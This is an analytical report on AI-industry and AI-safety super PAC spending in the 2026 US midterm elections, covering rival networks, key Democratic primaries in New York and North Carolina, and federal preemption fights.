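| Think Big | Democratic races | $18.5 million spent | Late November 2026 |
| American Mission | Republican races | $16.3 million spent | Late November 2026 |
| Building the Future | Candidates who favor data centers | $2.5 million spent | Late November 2026 |
| Build American AI | Nonprofit | About $50 million in cash, by its own account | August 31, 2026 |
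| Public First | Main super PAC | $4.9 million raised | September 30, 2026 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Democratic races | $16 million spent | Late October 2026 |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Republican races | $7.4 million spent | Late October 2026 |
| Public First Action | Nonprofit | Over $80 million raised, by its own account | June 30, 2026 |

After the election, both networks gave higher totals than those in the table. Public First said it had put more than $63 million into the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The table covers only spending for or against federal candidates. The later totals probably also include state races and issue advertisements, which may explain the large difference.

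Leading the Future has split its spending fairly evenly between Republican and Democratic candidates. By late November it had spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.3 million supporting Democrats, and $8.2 million attacking one Democrat, Bores. It had spent nothing against Republicans. Public First had spent two-thirds of its money supporting Democrats, mostly Bores.

### Meta and the Democratic groups

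Meta has its own committees, aimed mostly at state governments. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, listed four in June. The two largest, American Technology Excellence ($45 million) and META California ($20 million), were dormant. The other two, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, had spent a total of $1.9 million. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that over $1.2 million of Meta-backed money had gone into Texas primaries, including races for comptroller and the legislature. Meta has data centers in Texas, where officials disagree about whether to regulate them.

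Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that two Democratic operatives formed in June 2026, says its backers include union members, AI safety researchers and progressives. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that it has also taken money from current and former OpenAI employees and from John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Like Tomorrow Together, it wants Democrats to run against the AI industry, and it will spend against Democrats who don't. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that it spent over $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, who lost to another Democrat, and a similar amount against a Republican in Montana.

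### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future is modeled on the cryptocurrency group Fairshake. In 2024 a Fairshake affiliate spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto critic who chaired the Banking Committee. When Brown lost, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). According to *The Influence Machine*, one political operative told The New Yorker that crypto's allies would end the career of anyone even slightly critical of them.

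Brown might well have lost anyway, since Trump carried Ohio easily that year. But the spending against him can still deter other politicians if they believe it beat him. An industry cannot afford to defeat every critic, so it spends an enormous sum against one and hopes the rest decide that criticism isn't worth the risk.

Fairshake combined this with smaller payments to candidates who were expected to win, which rewarded allies and raised its win rate. In 2026 it claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side. Brown won his race to return to the Senate even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him.

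Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025. Weigel noted at the time that few Americans own cryptocurrency or think much about it, while anger at AI was growing quickly in both parties. An attack from the AI industry could therefore make its target more appealing to voters. Being targeted brought Bores, who was not close to being the front-runner, a good deal of attention.

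It is hard to establish whether the threat silenced anyone else, because a politician who keeps quiet out of fear has good reason not to admit it. Most of the testimony comes from the industry's opponents. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that the network wanted to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out" on AI safety, as quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Senator Chris Murphy has said some of his colleagues were afraid of the money. Governor Kathy Hochul was considering a weaker RAISE Act soon after the first advertisements against Bores appeared, but she had her own objections to the bill, and the industry was lobbying her directly.

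There is less evidence that strategists told candidates to avoid AI because of the money. The anonymous House staffer who warned Axios in January about condemning data centers gave similar advice, but was worried that Democrats would look one-sided rather than about the money. Other Democrats publicly gave the opposite advice. Murphy said in the spring that the party's "best approach is to make their spending an issue," according to Newsmax's *Voters Wary of AI, Crypto as Super PACs Surge* (2026). The day after Bores lost his primary, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that candidates who wanted safety rules were "far from silenced."

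### An illustration: the $10 million threat

Suppose a candidate in a House primary has a 40% chance of winning if she says nothing about AI. (All the numbers here are invented.) Sponsoring a safety bill would win her some votes and raise her chance by 3 percentage points. It might also draw a $10 million attack, which would lower her chance by 15 points. If the probability of an attack is *p*, speaking up is worth it when

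3 > 15 × *p*,

that is, when *p* is below 20%. With a 50% probability of attack, her chance of winning falls to 40 + 3 − 7.5 = 35.5%, so she keeps quiet.

A candidate's chance of being attacked depends on how many others sponsor the bill. A super PAC with $50 million, roughly what Leading the Future had in March, can pay for five such attacks. If 10 candidates sponsor the bill, each has a 50% chance of being a target, and all would have done better to stay silent. If 50 do, the risk falls to 10%, and each of them gains. The threat therefore works as long as candidates expect each other to stay silent, but fails once more than 25 sponsor the bill together.

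Two other changes would also make speaking the better choice for our candidate, even with a 50% risk of attack. If a rival network spent its own money to counter the attack, the damage might shrink from 15 points to 4. If voters came to care more about AI, the bill might be worth 8 points instead of 3. By the fall of 2026 both changes had happened to some degree, though nobody knows the real numbers.

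A frightened candidate may overestimate the effect of this spending. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after American Mission spent $877,000 to help his opponent. "I got crushed," he told the Los Angeles Times. The margin suggests he would have lost even without the advertisements.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

Few voters would have guessed who was paying for these advertisements. One praised a Republican congresswoman from Utah by saying Trump had endorsed her, and another praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. In Illinois, advertisements and fliers from the AI and cryptocurrency industries "only occasionally alluded" to either technology and mostly promised to fight Trump, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026).

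Both networks did this. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina. Its advertisements presented her as an opponent of Trump and of immigration raids and did not mention AI, as The Nation (2026) pointed out in a piece by a member of Justice Democrats, which backed her challenger.

Ads calling for lighter AI regulation would probably have hurt Leading the Future's candidates, which likely explains why it avoided them. In a Politico poll in April, 44% of Americans said AI was developing too quickly, and two-thirds backed lawmakers who had either imposed strict rules on AI or set broad principles for overseeing it. Public First's position was more popular, but AI was not yet a salient issue, and opposition to Trump was a safer subject in a Democratic primary in early 2026.

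Advertisements that don't mention AI can still deter politicians, who know who paid for an attack and why, even if voters do not. Only 9% of Americans in the April poll had heard of Leading the Future, against 48% for the National Rifle Association. But candidates have little doubt about what the network wants, because Build American AI has sent them a questionnaire about AI policy, much as a crypto group used to grade candidates on their support for the industry. Even an advertisement about Trump may therefore influence how the winner votes on AI in Congress, which is the donors' aim.

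### The retreat before November

The networks spent most of their money early. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used federal filings and independent race ratings to show that the networks put $50.7 million into the primaries. They spent $21.3 million on a single primary, which Bores lost. When The Intercept published Sledge's analysis on October 29, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

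*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), which summarizes the same analysis, reports that as of October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million. Less than a third of the $7.4 million went to competitive races, though Leading the Future's network had $34 million in cash. A CNBC count through October 20, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, put general election spending by supporters of stricter rules higher, at $6.9 million, probably because it included groups outside the Public First network. In both counts, about three-quarters of all the money had gone to primaries.

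Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, thinks the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and withdrew when they found out. The timing and Brockman's decision to stop giving both fit this explanation. But public anger can't fully explain the withdrawal, because Public First, which favors the rules most voters say they want, cut back even more.

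Leading the Future says it concentrated on primaries because money does more there to raise a candidate's profile and shape their approach to AI. This is self-serving but plausible, since the primary usually decides who wins a safe seat. A group that wants allies in both parties also has a reason to avoid the races that decide which party controls the House. By late September the two networks had spent $52.6 million on races for safe seats, according to a New York Times analysis cited in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*.

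The 5% figure was a little out of date by Election Day, because Leading the Future's affiliates spent heavily in South Carolina in the last weeks. Even so, the network spent $27.4 million of its $37.3 million on primaries.

### A fight over policy or between rivals?

Officially, the two networks want different laws. Public First opposes the preemption that Leading the Future seeks, and it wants transparency requirements for frontier developers and limits on exports of advanced chips. Anthropic goes further in its own proposals and says governments should eventually be able to block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. The disagreement is older than either network, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI was neglecting safety.

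The two companies are also direct competitors. Citation Needed's page on Public First notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its business. Large companies can afford compliance costs that would burden a startup, and Anthropic would gain if customers saw it as the responsible choice. But OpenAI is just as able to pay for audits and safety plans, so the compliance argument better explains why a large company might favor regulation than why two large companies would take opposite sides.

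Looking at the donors is a better way to test whether this spending is corporate rivalry. A researcher at Anthropic who gives to Public First may be acting from conviction or protecting the value of the company's stock, and the filings don't show which. An OpenAI employee who gives to Guardrails Alliance is opposing a network that the company's own president funded, and probably acting against the employee's own financial interest. A former partner of Andreessen and Horowitz who gives to the group is in a similar position. These gifts are small beside the Brockmans', but they are hard to explain as corporate rivalry. We can't judge the motives of Public First's unnamed donors in this way, which is a good reason to disclose their names.

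The spending fits neither account perfectly. The networks seldom fought over the same seat. In June, Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) that they had done so only in New York, although AP had reported them on opposite sides of an Illinois primary in March. In Florida, both supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor. Public First's advertisements cited his apparent opposition to preemption, while Leading the Future spent over $2 million on him before he came out in favor of state AI rules. Leading the Future's spending looks like a failed attempt to buy access to a likely winner.

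On balance, the policy reading better explains why there are two networks, because their demands differ in ways that would matter to companies and states. But AP noted that both networks opposed progressives who wanted heavier regulation and higher taxes on the wealthy. Foushee's challenger supported a federal ban on new data centers, and Foushee did not. *The Nation*'s *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* went further, describing AI money as one of three sources, along with cryptocurrency and the pro-Israel group AIPAC, that helped centrists in primary after primary. A left populist may therefore see the choice between the networks as a choice between two groups of AI executives.

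### Calls to refuse the money

In spring 2026, Bernie Sanders and five Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, asked party leaders to require primary candidates to reject super PACs funded by billionaires and corporations. Their letter said the AI industry had "already spent over $185 million this year alone," according to Common Dreams' *Bernie Sanders Leads Senators in Demand to End Super PACs* (2026). That figure is much too high for election spending, since the two networks had spent about $37 million by late June. The senators were probably counting money that donors had given or promised.

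The Democratic National Committee had passed a resolution condemning dark money in general terms, but Common Dreams' *'Must Be Done'* reported that the party had taken no concrete action by the time Sanders wrote again in August. He asked for a complete ban on super PACs in Democratic primaries, which he said the party had the power to impose.

Greg Casar made a narrower demand on September 30, after Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give more. Casar urged all Democrats to reject AI billionaires' money and said progressives had made Leading the Future "as toxic as AIPAC." An October poll by Data for Progress and Guardrails Action supports his claim. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that about three-quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received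 money from AI companies' super PACs. However, Guardrails Action campaigns against the industry, and the pollsters told respondents where the money came from, which voters would not learn from an advertisement about Trump.

A candidate's promise to refuse super PAC money is also weaker than it sounds, because super PACs don't give their money to candidates. She can ask a super PAC to stop helping her, but it doesn't have to comply. Her promise also doesn't stop a super PAC from attacking her, which is the part of the Fairshake model that candidates fear.

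The Abolish Super PACs Act would restrict funding for both attacks on candidates and support for them. Sanders and Representative Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, whom groups connected to AIPAC have spent heavily to defeat, proposed limiting an individual's contributions to a super PAC to $5,000, according to Common Dreams' *The Abolish Super PAC Act*. Leading the Future would need 5,000 people to give the maximum to replace Andreessen's $25 million. Public First would also lose most of its large gifts, and Guardrails Alliance would have to rely on small donors.

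The bill's sponsors call unlimited giving a loophole that judges created, but courts might strike down the bill's limit. In 2010, a federal appeals court struck down limits on donations to groups that spend independently of candidates, on the ground that such spending does not corrupt. If the new limit survived, some donors would probably move their money to nonprofits like Build American AI and Public First Action, where it would be harder to trace.

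## What did AI money change in the Democratic primaries of 2026?

Among the primaries where the AI networks spent most of their money, two Democratic contests caused the most argument. In North Carolina, Public First's committee for Democratic races helped an incumbent defeat a progressive who wanted to halt data center construction. In New York, both networks spent heavily on one candidate, Alex Bores, who lost to a rival with much the same views on AI. The results support few of the lessons that people on every side drew from these races.

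### Foushee and Allam in North Carolina

Valerie Foushee first won the Durham-area 4th district in 2022, after beating Nida Allam, a county commissioner, by nine points in the Democratic primary. AIPAC's super PAC and another tied to the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried spent over $3 million to help Foushee in that race. Allam ran again in 2026 with the support of Bernie Sanders and Justice Democrats, a group that backs progressive challengers. A new map also helped her by removing areas that had supplied about 22% of Foushee's 2022 votes and about 5% of Allam's, according to Ballotpedia's *North Carolina's 4th Congressional District election, 2026 (March 3 Democratic primary)* (2026). The district is safely Democratic.

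Both candidates wanted more regulation. Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, asked Congress for federal standards on how data centers affect local environments and infrastructure, according to NBC News' *Rep. Valerie Foushee defeats progressive challenger Nida Allam in North Carolina primary*. Allam backed Sanders's national moratorium. She also campaigned against a data center that a developer wanted to build on 190 acres of farmland near Apex, with 100 backup diesel generators. Foushee didn't support the project either, but thought local officials should decide.

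About 250 voters signed a letter asking the candidates to oppose the Apex project and refuse the technology industry's money. Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that Allam agreed. Foushee said "I haven't pledged anything" when a high school student asked her for a similar promise.

Two weeks before the vote, outside groups had spent about $1.1 million for Allam and $100,000 for Foushee. The largest of Allam's supporters, a new super PAC called American Priorities, had formed to counter AIPAC and had no particular connection to AI. Then Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Public First committee, entered the race. It spent $270,000 in one weekend and about $1.6 million in all, nearly three times what Foushee's own campaign had raised by mid-February. (The Intercept (2026) gave a figure of $1.3 million, which probably leaves out the last filings.)

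Foushee also benefited from $600,000 from Article One, a super PAC whose donors were unknown, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. By the end of the race, progressive groups had spent nearly $2 million for Allam. INDY Week, a local newspaper, concluded that the two candidates had received roughly equal outside support. The AI money therefore erased Allam's advantage in outside support but did not give Foushee a large one.

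The committee's advertisements left out AI, but Allam talked about it constantly. Her last advertisement attacked Foushee for benefiting from "the same AI corporation who powered Trump's attacks on Iran," a reference to the military's reported use of Anthropic's Claude. Few voters probably knew that Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts for election work.

Foushee won by 61,779 votes to 60,607, or 49.2% to 48.2%, according to Ballotpedia. A third candidate, who had raised no money, received 3,275 votes, more than the margin between the other two. Allam conceded the next day, saying, "The AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress." Foushee said her constituents had rejected baseless attacks from out-of-state groups, and she listed regulating AI among her priorities. Allam later argued that her campaign had pushed Foushee to oppose the Apex data center more strongly.

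The margin was 1,172 votes, so Allam would have won if 587 of Foushee's voters had chosen her instead. If the AI money changed that many minds, at a cost of about $2,700 each, it decided the race. That is quite possible, but the same reasoning applies to Article One's $600,000, the governor's endorsement of Foushee, or any other modest advantage she had. Allam's side also had about $2 million in outside help, so "bought" is too strong a word for Foushee's win.

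### Why safety money opposed a progressive

Allam and Public First both said they wanted to restrain the technology industry, but in different ways. Public First demands transparency and opposes preemption, neither of which requires a halt to data center construction. Foushee was one of three co-chairs in charge of drafting House Democrats' AI policy, which gave a group that wants to influence future law an obvious reason to help her. Dayen found that the network also bought $300,000 of advertisements for another co-chair, Josh Gottheimer.

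Public First's justification for its spending is more general. Its Democratic committee's slogan is "Supporting Democrats who put people before Big Tech." Brad Carson, who runs the network, denies that it is Anthropic's tool and says it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. According to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, he describes its contest with Leading the Future as one between "two philosophical movements," both with wealthy supporters. This explains Public First's opposition to Leading the Future better than its support for Foushee against Allam. Allam had also promised to reject support from technology super PACs, which was a practical obstacle to helping her.

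Critics saw the spending as closer to buying influence. Dayen pointed out that ads partly funded by a leading AI company were helping two of the three Democrats responsible for AI policy, which at least suggested a conflict of interest. In *AI Is the New AIPAC*, Usamah Andrabi of Justice Democrats (2026) called the spending "pay-to-play politics" and argued that AI companies, whatever their differences, all oppose candidates who would take on the industry. Allam thought the AI companies were trying to improve their image.

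Andrabi's organization had backed the losing candidate, but his suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic needs data centers as much as OpenAI does. However, a network that existed to protect data center construction would have been foolish to back Bores, Public First's largest beneficiary, who co-sponsored a New York bill for a one-year moratorium on new data centers. That bill was milder than the national pause Allam supported, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that Foushee's seat on the commission mattered more to the network than Allam's position on data centers.

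### Bores and Lasher in New York

New York's 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per person in the country. Bores, a state assemblyman, entered the race in October 2025 to succeed the retiring Representative Jerry Nadler. He had written the RAISE Act and promised to seek child-safety measures, a tax on companies' use of AI, and transparency about how large AI companies test their models, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*.

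Bores's main opponent was Assemblyman Micah Lasher, who had once worked for Nadler. Both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed Lasher. The other well-known candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican known for attacking Trump. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a data center moratorium, so the Democrats most likely to win nearly agreed on AI, yet Leading the Future attacked only Bores.

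One of the network's early advertisements predicted that laws like the RAISE Act would produce a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation," according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report. The network then focused on Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future called the job "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary, according to Scola's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Bores says he quit over Palantir's work for the agency. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's donors.

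Adam Billen of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation, told Scola that the two advertisements worked together, with the first showing politicians what would offend the network and the second showing them how unpleasant its opposition could be. Vlasto's explanation was that the network would run whatever campaign was most effective.

Bores had wealthy supporters too. They included Jobs and Democracy PAC, as well as Dream NYC, a super PAC that started with a large donation from one Anthropic employee. Another group, You Can Push Back, belonged to Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, who said he was responding to threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Politico linked Larsen's group to at least eight new social media accounts that promoted Bores.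 The group declined to comment.

The support for Bores gave his rivals a new way to attack him. Fortune (2026) reports that in a debate, Lasher accused him of telling "half the story" by complaining about one AI company's millions but leaving out the money from Anthropic and a crypto billionaire. Schlossberg said Bores was in the middle of a "civil war" between OpenAI and Anthropic. Bores replied that the fight was over whether to regulate powerful companies. His campaign also emphasized that he had never planned to run mainly on AI safety.

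On June 4, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed 56 direct contributions to Bores from Anthropic employees, totaling $186,000, and 21 from OpenAI employees, totaling $57,500.

### Counting the money

Published spending totals for the New York race range from about $10 million to over $29 million, mostly because they were counted on different dates and cover different groups. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives figures for only the two networks, while the $27 million in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) covers AI-related super PACs more broadly.

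| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, June 4 | $5.5 million | $4.2 million | $9.7 million | Four AI-related super PACs, before the final weeks |
| NOTUS, after the vote | About $13 million | About $8 million | About $21 million | Public First and Leading the Future only |
| Rogelberg, June 26 | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million | AI-related super PACs, apparently including Larsen's |
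| WYSU, July 14 | Not given separately | Not given separately | Over $23 million | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| WYSU, July 14 | Not given separately | Not given separately | Over $29 million | All AI and technology groups |

About two-thirds of the AI-related money arrived, or at least appeared in filings, in the last three weeks. These totals exclude the $10 million that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent to help Lasher. Counting that money and Leading the Future's $8 million, about $18 million went toward defeating Bores and $19 million toward electing him. The two sides were nearly equal, so it would be misleading to say that Bores lost despite outspending the AI industry by more than two to one.

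Lasher won on June 23 with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 34%, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026), published a week later. Schlossberg had 10.8%. Nina Schwalbe, a health care activist whom few had expected to do well, finished fourth, ahead of Conway.

Afterward, Bores said his opponents had tried to make politicians afraid but had instead learned "how ready people are to push back." Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Leading the Future's attacks had lifted Bores from single digits to within a few thousand votes of a seat. He found it revealing that the network did not celebrate. Asked about Bores's loss, Vlasto said only that the network would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails."

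Lasher told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you." Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress thought Public First had also failed, because it wanted to claim it had elected a champion of AI regulation. NOTUS counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race. Each view is defensible, because Leading the Future defeated the man it had chosen as an example, but the district elected a supporter of the same law.

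### Illinois and San Francisco

Leading the Future had mixed results in Illinois on March 17. In the 2nd district, its Democratic affiliate, Think Big, spent $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who pleaded guilty in a fraud scandal in 2013. Jackson had published an opinion piece about the benefits of AI in January, and the network committed its money over the following weeks, according to Heartland Signal's *Donna Miller projected to win Illinois 2nd District seat* (2026). Jackson lost to Miller, a county commissioner.

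Roll Call (2026) reported that the main progressive, state Senator Robert Peters, finished a distant third. Sanders had endorsed him, and Fairshake spent $817,000 against him. Groups and donors affiliated with AIPAC spent heavily for Miller. Peters said AIPAC, crypto and AI money had been spent to keep him out of Congress, but the AI industry's favorite in the race also lost.

AP's report that the two AI networks opposed each other in Jackson's race is doubtful. The story, carried by Fortune (2026), said Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million against Jackson, but Transformer's tracker, which links to federal filings, showed no AI money against him in May.

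Think Big did better in the 8th district, where it spent $1.1 million for Melissa Bean, a moderate former congresswoman. She defeated Junaid Ahmed, whom Sanders and Elizabeth Warren supported. But a group with reported ties to AIPAC spent $4 million on the race, and a cryptocurrency super PAC spent another $557,000 for Bean, according to ArcaMax. Think Big accounted for only about a fifth of the three groups' combined spending, so it is hard to credit its advertisements with much of her victory.

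In California's 11th district, Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, was running to succeed Nancy Pelosi. His opponents included Saikat Chakrabarti, a left-populist technology entrepreneur and former chief of staff to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi endorsed. Edelalon's *California Election Results 2026* (2026), which reproduces the count, gives Wiener 95,720 votes (40.7%) and Chan 69,823 (29.7%) with all precincts reporting on June 16. Chakrabarti was third, with 14.9% in the earlier state figures cited in KTVU's *Live 2026 election results* (2026).

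Writing frontier safety laws did not prevent Wiener from finishing first, but his result is weak evidence that voters preferred such laws to left populism. He had represented San Francisco for years and had a long record on other subjects. He had also polled far ahead of everyone else, and observers mostly treated the primary as a contest for second place, NOTUS (2026) reported. Wiener and Chan both advanced to November under California's top-two system, so Chakrabarti's immediate rival was Chan.

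### The limits of inference from primaries

Like Fairshake, the AI networks can build an impressive record by backing favorites. A super PAC that supports 20 incumbents, each with a 95% chance of winning, should expect 19 victories even if its advertisements have no effect. Kovacevich notes that AI groups mostly back incumbents, and Foushee was one. It is more useful to compare the networks' record with how often such candidates would have won anyway, which is fairly easy to estimate for a safe incumbent but much harder for a race as close as North Carolina's.

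New York has the opposite difficulty, because the attacks may have both helped and hurt Bores. They brought him attention, but they also exposed voters to repeated damaging claims about his work at Palantir. The attacks could have turned an obscure candidate into a serious contender and still kept him from gaining the last five points.

Calvin's comparison with Bores's early polling can't separate these effects. Most candidates for an open seat start out little known, and $19 million in supportive spending would raise almost any candidate's support. In March, after nearly $2 million in attacks, a Public First poll put Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. But Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that the rival networks' polls conflicted on whether the advertisements had worked. An Emerson College poll in May found Bores and Lasher about even.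 None of these polls can show how Bores would have done if Leading the Future had ignored him.

The result is also weak evidence of whether voters wanted AI regulated. About 73% of them chose Bores or Lasher, both sponsors of the RAISE Act, but they had many reasons to do so. Lasher had the party establishment behind him and campaigned largely on housing and affordability. People in the district whom The New Yorker informally interviewed cared as much about affordability, Israel and Trump as about AI. Neither New York nor North Carolina provided a cleaner test, which would need two credible candidates who disagreed about safety rules and were otherwise fairly similar.

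Observers disagreed about what the North Carolina primary between Nida Allam and Valerie Foushee tested. Darrell West of Brookings told NOTUS that it was partly a litmus test on AI. Michigan Public's *Nida Allam concedes to Valerie Foushee in closely-watched primary* (2026) called it an early test of the desire for generational change, since Allam was 32 and Foushee was 69. The candidates differed on both AI and age, and a single result can't show which difference moved more votes.

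Some participants took positions before the vote that almost no likely result would have counted against. Before New York voted, Carson said a very narrow defeat for Bores would still prove there was support for AI regulation. He also said Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and "We win either way." He described the candidates' positions fairly, and he also warned against reading too much into the outcome.

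One junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI legislation, as Molly White told NPR, so the networks may care more about the message to other candidates than about the seats. After the New York race, Leading the Future could point to Bores's defeat, and Public First could show that a candidate who angered the industry might receive $13 million in help. Other politicians may reasonably doubt that they would get as much. Kovacevich thought another battle on that scale was unlikely.

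If the money changed the AI policy of any of these districts, it most likely did so in North Carolina, where Foushee and Allam disagreed about a national data center moratorium and fewer than 600 voters could have reversed the result. The networks and their allies spent about 17 times as much in New York, but the choice there was between two sponsors of the same safety law.

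## Have Democratic and Republican leaders taken opposite sides?

Democrats who fight each other over AI in primaries could still unite against Republicans in Washington. The parties came closest to a clear split on AI safety in September 2026, when Trump called the field's central worry a hoax and Democratic leaders in Congress demanded action. But many Republicans did not take his side, and most of the serious bills have sponsors from both parties. An earlier fight over preemption also divided Republicans from each other more than it divided them from Democrats.

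### Preemption after the 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. No Democrat voted for it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with support from all 47 members of the Democratic caucus and 52 of the 53 Republicans. Maria Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the amendment, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

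Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the ban, tried to save it with a compromise that exempted some kinds of state law. Blackburn rejected the new wording because it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," as quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. Cruz then voted against the ban. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, and he opposed the budget bill as a whole, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

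The senators agreed less than the vote count suggests. Without Blackburn's support the ban was going to lose, so its supporters had little to gain by voting for it. The senators who led the opposition were also mostly concerned with technology accountability. Cantwell, for example, talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Republican governors wanted to protect their states' powers, and a majority of them signed a letter against the ban, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. The vote is therefore weak evidence about either party's view of AI safety, though it is good evidence that Republicans were divided over preemption.

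Republican supporters of preemption tried again that November. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate" AI, Weigel reported. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called preemption a subsidy to Big Tech and soon proposed AI rules for his own state. House Republican leaders failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and Trump turned to executive action.

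The order he signed on December 11 gave a new Justice Department task force the sole job of fighting state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws were "onerous," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026 the FTC went further by seeking comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's first AI act wherever they conflicted. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission lacks the authority to do this.

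The White House also pressured Republicans in the states. In February it told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, and considered it "unfixable." The bill, which was similar to California's SB 53, had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican state senator and still won the June primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

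In Congress, the most important attempt at preemption since 2025 has come from both parties. The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4 would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, listed two industry groups among its supporters and the AFL-CIO, the labor federation, among the critics of its preemption clause. Opposition in the states was also bipartisan. A group of 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress on June 16 to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

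Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but that its sweeping preemption of state law would make the bill do more harm than good (Bullock (2026), *Congress Should Do Something*). The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause in July, when they turned the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The new bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office named the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind of law it had in mind, but all three had already been enacted, which leaves some doubt about what "new" means.

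On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption," which would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones. If federal law gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, for example, a state could still require reports within 24, whereas the July clause would block a new state rule of this kind. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that a floor might leave the industry with the same patchwork of rules it has now. CCIA estimates that full preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that it assumes would come from faster AI adoption.

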